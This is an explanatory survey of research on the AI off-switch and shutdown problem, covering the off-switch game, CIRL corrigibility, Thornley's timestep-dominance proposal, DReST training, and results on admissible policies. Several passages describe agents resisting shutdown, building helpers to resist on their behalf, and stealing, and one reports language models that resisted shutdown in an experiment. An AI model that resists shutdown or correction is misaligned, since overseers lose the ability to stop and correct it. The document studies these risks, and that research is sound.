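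For example, suppose the robot gives the value 10 a probability of 0.9. Acting is then worth 9 − 2 = 7, and waiting is worth 9, because the human prevents the loss of 20. In general, waiting beats the better of the two alternatives by the smaller of the expected harm she prevents (2 here) and the expected benefit she lets through (9 here). The paper compares this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well. Here the information is her decision, which reveals whether U is positive or negative.

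Both ties in the table are same-outcome ties, so mistakes about how much the action is worth can't break them. If the action is good, the robot carries it out whether it waits or acts right away, and if the action is bad, the robot ends up off whether it waits or switches itself off.

The result requires the person's decision to depend on U. If the robot expects her to toss a coin, waiting gives it an even chance of acting or being off, which is worth 3.5. A lottery between two options is never worth more than the better one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore distinguish being switched off by a person from being switched off by a lightning strike.

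This also explains why the robot's uncertainty matters. Normally, a robot that is unsure whether an action is worth 10 or −20 behaves exactly like one that is certain it is worth 7, because the expected payoff is the same. But only the first robot can learn something from the human's decision, because the second is already certain what the action is worth.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability r, whatever the action is worth. She then allows a good action with probability 1 − r and a bad one with probability r, so waiting is worth

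9(1 − r) − 2r = 9 − 11r.

This is more than 7 if r is below 2/11, or about 18%. But waiting no longer weakly dominates acting, because the table now needs columns for her mistakes, and in the column where she blocks a good action, waiting yields 0 and acting yields 10.

The robot's tolerance for her mistakes depends on how much doubt it has. Let q be the probability it gives to the action's being harmful. By waiting, it avoids an expected loss of 20q(1 − r) but gives up an expected benefit of 10(1 − q)r. It therefore does better to wait than to act if

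r < 2q/(1 + q).

A cost of asking has a similar effect. If each question costs the human c in time and attention, and she never makes mistakes, waiting beats acting only if c is less than 20q. Here are both limits for several levels of doubt:

| Robot's probability of harm | Waiting is better if her error rate is below | Waiting is better if asking costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 2 |
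| 1% | 2% | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 0 | never strictly better | never strictly better |

In the last row, a robot that is certain of 10 gets 10 by acting and 10(1 − r) by waiting, so it stops waiting if there is any chance of a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in Corollary 1 that if the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Theorem 1 holds for any belief, but once people can make mistakes or asking itself lowers the payoff, the less uncertain the robot is, the more easily it loses its incentive to wait.

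The same limits determine what the robot would conclude from a refusal. Suppose she makes mistakes 5% of the time. If the robot started with a 10% doubt, her refusal raises the probability of harm to 68%, and the action's expected value falls to about −10. If it started with a 1% doubt, her refusal raises the probability to only 16%, so the robot would conclude that she had probably made a mistake. The action's expected value is still about 5.

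Real people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to her and a larger β makes her less reliable. If β is 5, she allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one only 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7.9, compared with 7 for acting without her approval. If β is 10, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and waiting is worth only 6.3.

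They also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Waiting beats the better alternative by

σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her tending to overrule the robot when it is wrong, which shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

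The benefit of waiting can shrink very fast as σ falls. Suppose μ is 1 and the human is perfectly rational. Waiting adds 0.083 to the expected payoff if σ is 1, 0.004 if σ is 0.5, and only 0.000002 if σ is 0.25. In the last case, almost any loss from waiting or chance of error would outweigh the benefit.

Sometimes the robot is right not to wait for human approval. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving properly, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

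Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions of a normal distribution and a particular formula for mistakes. They describe the situation with five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action helps, G its average benefit if it does, and L its average cost if it harms. Let g be the probability that the human allows a helpful action, and b the probability that she blocks a harmful one. The expected payoffs are

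Act: pG − (1 − p)L

Wait: pgG − (1 − p)(1 − b)L.

Waiting is better than acting if the harm the human prevents, b(1 − p)L, exceeds the benefit she blocks, (1 − g)pG. In the running example, a lenient human who allows every good action and half of the bad ones makes waiting worth 8. An overcautious human who blocks every bad action and a quarter of the good ones makes it worth 6.75, less than acting. Wrongly allowing bad actions makes waiting less useful but can't by itself make it worse than acting, so only wrongly blocking good actions gives the robot a reason to act without asking.

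The formulas assume that the human is as likely to misjudge a helpful action when it helps a lot as when it helps a little, and similarly for harmful actions. If she mostly misjudges actions with small effects, G in the second line should be the average benefit of the helpful actions she *allows* and L the average harm from the harmful ones she allows, so the original five numbers are not enough.

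### Repeated requests

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes the off-switch game's assumptions that the human is rational, that asking carries no penalty and that the players meet only once. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a robot tries to serve a human whose preferences it has to learn. A corrigible machine lets people correct it or switch it off.

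Repetition matters because a robot that is off can't help later. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 to the human and one worth 1. In the first round the robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to switch off. If it does, she can't benefit from the good action in the other 99 rounds. The robot would serve her better by skipping the round and proposing the good action in the next one.

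Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. A rational human will then choose "switch off" only when nothing else the robot might do is worthwhile, so the robot has no reason to stay on when she does.

They expect human mistakes to become more common when the robot proposes long and complicated plans, because these are harder to judge. The robot could ask about one simple step at a time instead, but the interruptions add up. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate would be practically useless. The best robot therefore takes some actions without asking.

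Freedman and Gleave don't think this is necessarily dangerous. In their examples, robots that fail the strict test of corrigibility usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out a plan that the human has just rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree and working out how far a robot can fall short of it without causing a catastrophe.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

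Even a perfectly rational human can make bad decisions if she lacks information that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, illustrate this with a human who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has some code that is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

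| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its request. With version 1.0, she expects −1 from running the code, so she refuses. With version 2.0, she expects 2, so she agrees. They get 1 on average.

They do better if the robot runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0. The four payoffs are now 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well.

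When the robot has legacy code, acting weakly dominates waiting, given how the human decides. If her system is version 1.0, they get 3 if the robot acts and 0 if it waits, because she refuses permission. If her system is version 2.0, the code runs and they get −1 either way. This reverses the result of the original game, even though she makes the best decisions she can with what she knows.

If the robot could tell her which code it had, waiting would be best again. She would run the code only when it suited her system, and their average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal if the robot can communicate everything it has observed, or if its observations add nothing to the human's. If the human's observations add nothing to the robot's, it never needs to wait.

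Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot wait *less*. In another version of the example, there are three versions of the operating system and two kinds of code, and all six combinations are equally likely:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot should always wait. She then approves only version 2.0, and they get 1 on average. If she can see the whole number, the robot does best to run code A immediately and wait only with code B. She can then infer from its request that the code is B, so she knows to reject version 1.0 and approve version 1.1. This gives them 4/3 on average, compared with 7/6 if the robot always waited.

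Giving the robot less information can also make it wait less. Letting it send the human more messages can have the same effect if it still can't tell her everything. In one set of examples, one extra message changes the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

These policies maximize the human's expected payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues worry about them because the payoffs may not represent everything she cares about. In the first example, a robot that always waits gives up 0.75 on average. A designer who suspects that the payoff table omits a serious harm might well accept that loss, but a robot whose only goal is to maximize the payoffs in the table has no reason to.

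### A robot that rules out the truth

In all these games, the robot gives the truth a positive probability. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot that gives it zero probability because its programmers made a mistake.

The robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to her. She knows the risky option's value and tells the robot what to do. There is a 90% chance that the programmers described her possible preferences correctly, and a 10% chance that they made a sign error that makes the robot think the risky option is worth 54 when it is really worth −50.

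The faulty robot is still uncertain about her preferences, but both of the values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are greater than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever she tells it. This gives her a 5% chance of losing 50, which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she orders. Carey shows that adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow it.

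A small doubt about the programming would have made a large difference. Suppose the robot assigned a 1% chance to a sign error and expected the human to recommend the wrong option 0.5% of the time. It would initially give −50 a probability of 0.5%. If she recommended the safe option, this probability would rise to 50% and the risky option's expected value would fall to about −11, so the robot would follow her advice.

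But the designers would have to include this doubt in advance, along with every other one that might matter, and Carey is skeptical that they can. The theorems about deference assume that the robot updates its beliefs correctly from a prior that includes the truth, and in practice it would have to rely on approximations. He also points out that people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. A robot that obeys only when its goals and beliefs are free of serious errors may ignore the switch in those cases.

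Smitha Milli and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a robot could test its model before relying on it, by first following orders and checking how well the model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the robot keeps following orders from then on. Carey objects that a model can pass this test and still be wrong. Suppose the human keeps choosing the better of two actions that the robot's model treats as the same. The robot predicts her choices perfectly, but when it begins to act on its own, it might choose the worse action every time.

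### Keeping the robot uncertain

Even a robot with a good model becomes less uncertain as it learns. Once it has learned everything it can about the human's preferences, it has no reason to consult her, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have called the problem of fully updated deference. The incentive to consult her can disappear well before that. Suppose she has approved a thousand similar actions in the running example, and the robot now assigns the next one a 0.1% chance of being harmful. It will stop asking unless her error rate is below 0.2%, even if she is as reliable as before.

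This is a problem only if the robot's confidence is unjustified. If she makes mistakes 5% of the time and the chance of harm really is 0.1%, acting is worth 9.97 and waiting 9.49, so she is better off if the robot acts without asking. But if circumstances have changed and the chance of harm is really 20%, acting is worth 4 and waiting 7.4. Waiting would help her most when the robot is confident and wrong, but because it is confident, it has no reason to wait.

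Gleave makes a similar point when introducing his paper with Freedman. He thinks it may be fine for a robot to stop deferring if it has learned the human's preferences perfectly. But a robot that is wrongly convinced she loves vanilla ice cream might dismiss her request for chocolate as a cognitive bias. He favors a robot that asks only when it is uncertain, provided its uncertainty is calibrated. For example, about 1% of the actions that it thinks have a 1% chance of harm should turn out to be harmful.

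Designers could also make the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a company that builds a robot for customers it knows only from market research. Each customer gives the robot an imperfect indication of what she wants. If the company programs the robot to treat these indications as less reliable than they are, the robot has a stronger incentive to wait, but it becomes less useful because it chooses worse actions to propose. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

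Extra doubt can still be worthwhile, as insurance can. Suppose the human never makes mistakes, asking lowers the payoff by 1, and the designers estimate a 1% chance of harm but program the robot to assume 10%, which makes it wait. If their estimate is right, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.9, so the human loses 0.8. If the true chance is 20%, acting is worth 4 and waiting 7, so she gains 3. If these are the only two possibilities, the extra doubt is worthwhile when the chance that the designers are wrong is more than about 21%.

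The more recent *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models how the robot forms its beliefs. The human first compares pairs of options, and the robot estimates her preferences from her answers. She can make mistakes, especially between options that she values almost equally. The paper proves that the robot must then remain uncertain about her preferences if it is to defer to her. She must also be reliable enough.

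*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) reports 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's preferences from 30 comparisons, some of them wrong. The robot never deferred to her when it calculated only a best estimate of her preferences, but sometimes did when it calculated a probability distribution over them. Approximations of this distribution that needed less computation produced similar decisions to a more accurate method. A designer therefore doesn't need perfect probabilities to preserve some incentive to defer, but the incentive depends on uncertainty that a system loses if it outputs only its best guess.

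Benavoli and colleagues also criticize the usual way of collecting these comparisons, which forces people to pick one option even when they can't compare the two. Suppose an employee cares about both saving money and treating customers generously. If she has to choose between a cheap policy and a generous one, her answer may change from day to day as she weighs these aims differently. The robot would treat her reversals as mistakes, and the more mistakes it expects from her, the less reason it has to consult her. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they can't compare the options.

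Under any of these proposals, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences has no reason to wait for approval from a human who makes mistakes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) don't rely on the robot being uncertain about those preferences. Nayebi makes deference a separate goal that takes priority over being useful.

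## Comparing plans separately for each possible shutdown time

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a way to stop a machine from resisting shutdown that doesn't depend on the machine being uncertain about human preferences or valuing obedience. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He suggests that the agent compare its plans separately for each possible shutdown time.

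### Timestep dominance

Divide time into steps, and suppose a number measures how well the agent achieves its goals at each step before shutdown. Add these numbers up to get a total. Plan X timestep-dominates plan Y if

1. given shutdown at any particular timestep, X's expected total is at least as high as Y's, and
2. given shutdown at some timestep, X's expected total is higher.

The two plans must also give positive probability to the same shutdown times, counting "never" as one of them. Thornley's principle is that the agent should prefer X to Y whenever X timestep-dominates Y.

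Suppose plan X leaves the button alone, and early and late shutdown are then equally likely. Plan Y spends 1 on blocking the button, which makes late shutdown 90% likely:

| | Total if shutdown is early | Total if shutdown is late | Probability of late shutdown | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Y | 2 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.7 |

An agent that maximizes its expected total blocks the button. But X yields 1 more than Y at every possible shutdown time, so X timestep-dominates Y, and an agent that follows Thornley's principle does not block the button.

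This comparison is weak dominance with the shutdown times as the states. It doesn't use the probabilities of those times, so X would still dominate if blocking the button made late shutdown 99% likely, or if the agent had badly misjudged that probability. But each entry in the table is an average over everything else that might happen given that plan and shutdown time, so it still depends on the agent's other probabilities.

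### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Plan Y changes the probabilities of the states, and dominance is normally a bad guide when a choice does this, as it was for the student who didn't study for his exam. Thornley (2025) replies in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that dominance reasoning misleads only someone who cares which state comes about. The student would rather study and pass than not study and fail, but Thornley wants an agent with no preference between getting 5 before a late shutdown and getting 3 before an early one.

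Thornley calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers one option to another if it would reliably choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random.

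Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose an agent could earn $1 in a short life, or either $1 or $2 in a long one. If it were indifferent between the short life and each of the long ones, it would also have to be indifferent between the two long ones, which would make it bad at managing money. Under POST, it chooses at random between the short life and either long one, but reliably picks $2 over $1 when both lives are long. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that improving one of two options doesn't always give it a preference between them. Thornley compares this to someone who can't decide between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still can't if the mint comes with chocolate chips. Enough raisins in the mint would give Thornley a preference, but no improvement, however large, gives his agent a preference between lives of different lengths.

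John Wentworth and David Lorell objected that incomplete preferences lead agents to play strictly dominated strategies. For example, a customer might trade mint chocolate chip for pistachio, then trade the pistachio for plain mint, which she likes less than mint chocolate chip. Sami Petersen disputes this objection in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan that avoids such a sequence and stick to it. Some philosophers think it irrational to let past choices affect present ones in this way, but Thornley only needs such an agent to be trainable.

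POST is about trajectories, but real agents don't know exactly when shutdown will come. Thornley therefore adds the assumption that competent agents don't pay to shift probability between outcomes when they have no preference between any of them. For example, if a wheel decides which flavor of free ice cream a customer gets, and she has no preference between any of the flavors, she shouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias it. Together with an extension of POST to uncertain outcomes, this assumption implies that the agent never pays to shift probability between shutdown times. Thornley now calls this condition Neutrality, and it is much like the timestep dominance principle.

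Thornley thinks an agent that chooses at random between lives of different lengths won't choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent will give every shutdown time some positive probability whatever it does. All its plans then have the same possible shutdown times, and Neutrality requires it to choose the plan that dominates. He defends the claim about probabilities with one of the arguments for regularity, that no evidence could raise a shutdown time's probability from zero. The dart cases aren't a problem here, since timesteps can be numbered and each can have a positive probability.

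### When neither plan dominates

Thornley expects that resisting shutdown will nearly always use at least a little time, energy or computing power that the agent could have put toward its goals. If so, some plan that allows shutdown will timestep-dominate any plan that resists it. An exception is an agent that builds a factory in the most convenient place and happens to cover the shutdown button. Thornley proposes guarding against such accidents by having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

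The amount by which resisting reduces a plan's yield is the margin for error. In the example, X yields 1 more than Y at both times, so it still dominates if every entry in the table is off by less than 0.5. If resisting reduced the yield by only 0.01, much smaller errors could matter. If Y yielded 3.01 instead of 2 after an early shutdown, neither plan would dominate, even though X would still yield 1 more after a late one.

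One critic argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that most choices will be like this and that nearly every way of deciding them would be catastrophic. Thornley replied that timestep dominance doesn't have to settle every choice, as long as it rules out resisting shutdown. But a useful agent needs some way to make the other choices. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next timestep if it is still running. Taking the money now earns $1 whether or not the agent is shut down early, while investing earns nothing if it is and $3 if it isn't. Neither option dominates, even if early shutdown has only a 1% chance.

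In the 2025 paper, Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, that settles such cases. Let uᵢ(X) be the expected utility of X given shutdown at time i. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ uᵢ(X) > Σ uᵢ(Y),

where the sums run over all the possible shutdown times, and no term is multiplied by the probability of its time. Investing scores 3 and taking the money now scores 2, so the agent invests. In the example where Y yields 3.01 or 5, X scores 9 and Y scores 8.01, so the agent leaves the button alone.

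Adding these utilities requires a common scale. Designers can set one by, for example, training the agent to be indifferent between a bet that pays an extra dollar if it is shut down early and a bet that pays an extra dollar if it is shut down late, when both are equally likely. The agent then doesn't mind losing a little utility at one shutdown time if it gains as much at another. If X has a higher sum than Y, a series of such exchanges can turn a slightly worse version of X into a plan that dominates Y. Neutrality and the transitivity of preference then imply that the agent prefers X to Y.

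The scale can also give some shutdown times more weight than others. Counting a dollar half as much when shutdown comes early has the same effect as treating early shutdown as half as likely. A neutral+ agent therefore acts like an ordinary maximizer that is certain its choices can't affect when shutdown comes, although its beliefs can be accurate.

Neutrality+ is less robust than dominance because its recommendations can depend on these weights. In the example with 3.01, the choice is fairly safe, since Neutrality+ would favor Y only if early shutdown had more than 100 times the weight of late shutdown. Thornley has a more worrying example, in which an agent cares only about making paperclips. It expects to make 1 paperclip given early shutdown and 3 given late shutdown if it allows shutdown, compared with 0 and 10 if it resists. The 10 is high because surviving after resisting would be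 evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make many paperclips. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, but with equal weights Neutrality+ favors resisting, since 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3.

Thornley replies that surviving after *hardly* resisting would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would make only a token effort to resist. In his version, that effort raises the agent's chance of avoiding early shutdown from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects such evidence to matter less as the agent learns how powerful it is. Both replies are predictions about the agent's beliefs, and comparing plans at each shutdown time offers no protection if these predictions are wrong.

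### Changing the averages

An agent can also make a plan look better at some shutdown time without improving any outcome. Thornley adapts an example from Nate Soares and colleagues, who described the problem in 2015 as "managing the news".

Suppose an agent is certain to earn $2, and then a coin decides its prospects. If the coin lands badly, it earns nothing more and shutdown comes late. If it lands well, there is an 80% chance of early shutdown, and otherwise the agent earns another $3 before a late shutdown. Its average total given late shutdown is

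(0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5.

Before the coin lands, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf, but only if the coin lands well. This cuts the chance of early shutdown in that case to 20%, so the average given late shutdown becomes

(0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ 3.33.

The total given early shutdown is 2 whether or not the agent builds the robot. If the robot is free, building it therefore timestep-dominates not building it, so a neutral agent builds a robot that will resist the agent's shutdown. The robot raises the average total given late shutdown by making it more likely that the profitable lives are long, without making any possible life more profitable.

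If the robot costs $1, the averages fall to 1 and 2.33, and not building it dominates. At lower costs, the choice depends on Neutrality+, and with equal weights the agent builds the robot if it costs less than about $0.42. Thornley thinks this is unlikely to cause much trouble in practice. The agent has to commit itself before it gets the news, because afterwards it would no longer want to pay for resistance. Such commitments take resources, and a neutral agent will make them in whatever way uses the fewest. He expects that this will usually mean not trying to hide them, so people could notice and shut the agent down.

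### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy POST by giving them less reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length. This method is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agents face the choice many times but can't observe or remember which lengths they chose before, so they can't keep their reward high by alternating between lengths. They do best by choosing the length at random and then earning as much reward as they can within that length.

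Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried the method on agents in gridworlds, small boards of squares that an agent moves around. The agents learned to choose between lengths at random and to pursue their goals effectively within each length. But these agents were tabular, meaning they learned what to do in each situation separately, so the experiment was only a limited test of the method.

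Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks. In their gridworlds, the agent collects coins and can step on a button that delays shutdown. They measure neutrality by

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the agent's life has length l. With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could expect to collect in a life of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. According to David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

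The researchers also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in a new setting where they could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Cullen and colleagues report these changes from DReST training:

| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 to 0.30 | 0.42 to 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the most likely option | 0.59 to 0.01 | 0.53 to 0.00 |

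If the trained Qwen always took its most likely option, it would give something up to influence shutdown on about 1% of prompts. If it picked options at random according to its probabilities, it would do so about 30% of the time. Neutrality requires that it never do so. The models may have learned to choose at random in cases where they should have consistently refused. The training had an effect outside the setting it was designed for, but it didn't produce the preference that Thornley's argument needs.

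In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a reader of *The Shutdown Problem* doubted that training could instill timestep dominance in a way that generalizes robustly, and pointed out that an agent may be unsure which of its actions dominate. Thornley is optimistic because POST is simple. Training an agent to do what people want, or even never to resist shutdown, requires teaching it complicated human distinctions, such as the one between avoiding shutdown by pleasing a user and avoiding it by manipulating her. POST requires only that the agent choose randomly between lengths. The results with Qwen and Llama suggest that getting from random choice to reliable neutrality is harder.

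### What neutrality costs

An agent that won't give anything up to delay shutdown also won't take care to avoid provoking it. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next timestep, it will earn another $100. The chance of that is 99% if it works and 1% if it steals, so the user can expect $100 from working and only $3 from stealing. But for each possible shutdown time, stealing earns $1 more than working, so a neutral agent steals.

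Thornley accepts that this is a drawback but points out that people can still shut the agent down and retrain it. If they train it to care about breaking the law, so that stealing is worth 0 to it instead of 2, working dominates. The agent would still care about other kinds of damage. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count, and a neutral robot can have good reason to wait before crossing the road.

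Thorstad thinks the drawback is more serious. He compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not he ends up in jail, he would rather have kept the money. Suppose an agent in the gridworlds can collect one coin in a short life and 100 in a long one. An agent that always delays shutdown collects 100, while one that chooses between the two lives at random collects 50.5 on average. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because each does as well as possible in the time it has. The random agent's loss grows without limit as the number of coins available in the long life increases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

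Whether this drawback is acceptable depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing would be harmful, so an agent that cares about people would have a reason to comply. He discusses an experiment in which 13 language models were told, while solving math problems, that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

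Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions may account for much of this behavior, and that the experiment provides little evidence about situations in which an agent could do serious harm. Thornley, however, intends POST as a third line of defense, in case developers fail to make agents do what people want and also fail to make them averse to resisting shutdown. If both efforts fail, an agent might not care about even a clear request.

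## Why an undominated policy can still behave badly

An agent that follows Thornley's principle will often have no plan that timestep-dominates all the others, so the most it can do is avoid dominated plans. It can always do this in a finite table, because a best reply to any full-support belief is undominated.

With infinitely many options, avoiding dominated ones can be impossible. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) describes a problem in which someone has to name a number above 0 and at most 1, and then loses that amount. Whatever number she names, half of it would have been better, so every choice is dominated. The more common difficulty is that avoiding dominated options is easy and rules out very little.

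### A guess that ignores the evidence

A statistician watches 100 tosses of a coin and has to estimate its bias, the probability that it lands heads. Her loss is the square of the distance between her estimate and the truth. She could use the proportion of heads she saw, or she could ignore the tosses and always guess 0.3. These are her expected losses:

| True bias | Uses the proportion of heads | Always guesses 0.3 |
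|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0021 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.36 |

Always guessing 0.3 does better only if the bias is between about 0.26 and 0.35. If the bias is 0.9, her expected loss is 400 times as large. Yet always guessing 0.3 is admissible, because no other rule dominates it. When the bias is 0.3, this rule loses nothing. Every possible sequence of heads and tails has a positive probability at that bias, so a rule that gives any other answer after even one sequence has a positive expected loss there and can't dominate.

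A sensible rule can fail the same test. Suppose she measures each of ten unrelated quantities once, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. If she uses the measurements as her estimates, the expected total squared error is 10. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that this rule is inadmissible, because another rule has a smaller expected total whatever the ten quantities are. A rule he later published with Willard James, which pulls all ten estimates towards zero, has an expected total of only 2 if the quantities are all zero.

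Wald's theorems connect admissible rules with Bayesian rules, which minimize expected loss under some belief about the state. Every admissible rule is Bayesian when there are finitely many states, as in Ferguson's result, but with infinitely many states this is guaranteed only if the problem meets further conditions, as Duanmu and Roy explain.

Always guessing 0.3 is Bayesian only for someone who is already certain that the bias is 0.3. Someone who gave 0.9 any positive probability would have to raise her guess after seeing 100 heads, even if 0.3 and 0.9 were the only possible biases. The theorem that matches admissible strategies with full-support beliefs doesn't apply here, because the guesser can choose from infinitely many numbers.

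*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) proves, without any conditions on the problem, that a rule is admissible if and only if it is at least as good as every other ordinary rule under some belief that gives each state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability. For the rule that always guesses 0.3, the belief can put all but an infinitesimal probability on a bias of 0.3. Any other rule has an ordinary positive loss if the bias is 0.3, and the infinitesimal chance of a different bias can't make up for that loss. So a statistician can regard every bias as possible, see 100 heads in a row, and still guess 0.3 without using a dominated rule.

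### When every computable environment is possible

An agent that acts in an unfamiliar world needs a policy, which specifies what to do after every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, ask which policies are undominated if the world could be any environment that a computer program could produce. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives every such environment a positive probability, higher for simpler ones, and maximizes its expected reward. Running it would take infinite computing power, but researchers have used it as an ideal of intelligent behavior.

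In 2002 Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which here means undominated. Leike and Hutter show that this is no achievement, because every policy is. Suppose someone claims that policy Q dominates policy P:

1. Q must earn more than P in some environment, so there is some history after which the two policies take different actions.
2. Now consider an environment that reproduces the observations and rewards of that history. It then pays 1 forever if the agent takes P's next action, and 0 forever if it takes any other.
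3. P and Q earn the same until they diverge, and P earns more from then on. So Q doesn't dominate P.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments", since each one keeps a particular policy from being dominated. The program for a buddy environment has to store only a finite history and one action, so it exists however complicated P is. Even a policy designed to earn as little reward as possible has buddy environments, and is therefore undominated. Considering only simpler environments doesn't help much, because the ones in the proof need only finitely many states.

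### Dogmatic priors

An agent could reasonably give buddy environments little weight because they are strange, but its behavior would then depend on its prior, the belief it starts with. Leike and Hutter show that a prior can give every computable environment a positive probability and still lead the agent to behave terribly.

For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, one can define an environment that behaves exactly as AIXI's original prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. A *dogmatic* prior puts most of its weight on this environment and distributes the rest as the original prior did.

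Suppose the agent assigns the punishing environment a probability of 1/1.01, or about 99%. If it deviates from the policy, it can expect at most about 0.0099 per step, even if it thinks every other environment would then give the maximum reward of 1 forever. So as long as it expects more than 0.01 per step from the policy, it does better to follow it. While it does, the punishing environment and the original prior predict the same observations, so nothing it observes can lower the probability it assigns to the punishing environment. It might actually be able to get 1 per step by trying something else.

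The agent's belief that it will be punished doesn't have to be this strong if the policy yields a moderately high reward. An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 per step from obeying will obey whenever it gives the punishing environment a probability above one half, because disobeying could yield at most 1 in the other environments.

Leike and Hutter give several examples. An agent that earns 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly can get stuck with a policy that is right a third of the time, although guessing at random would be right half the time. An agent choosing between slot machines can stay forever with any machine that pays something on average. Its beliefs about its own policy become accurate, but it never learns what the other machines would have paid.

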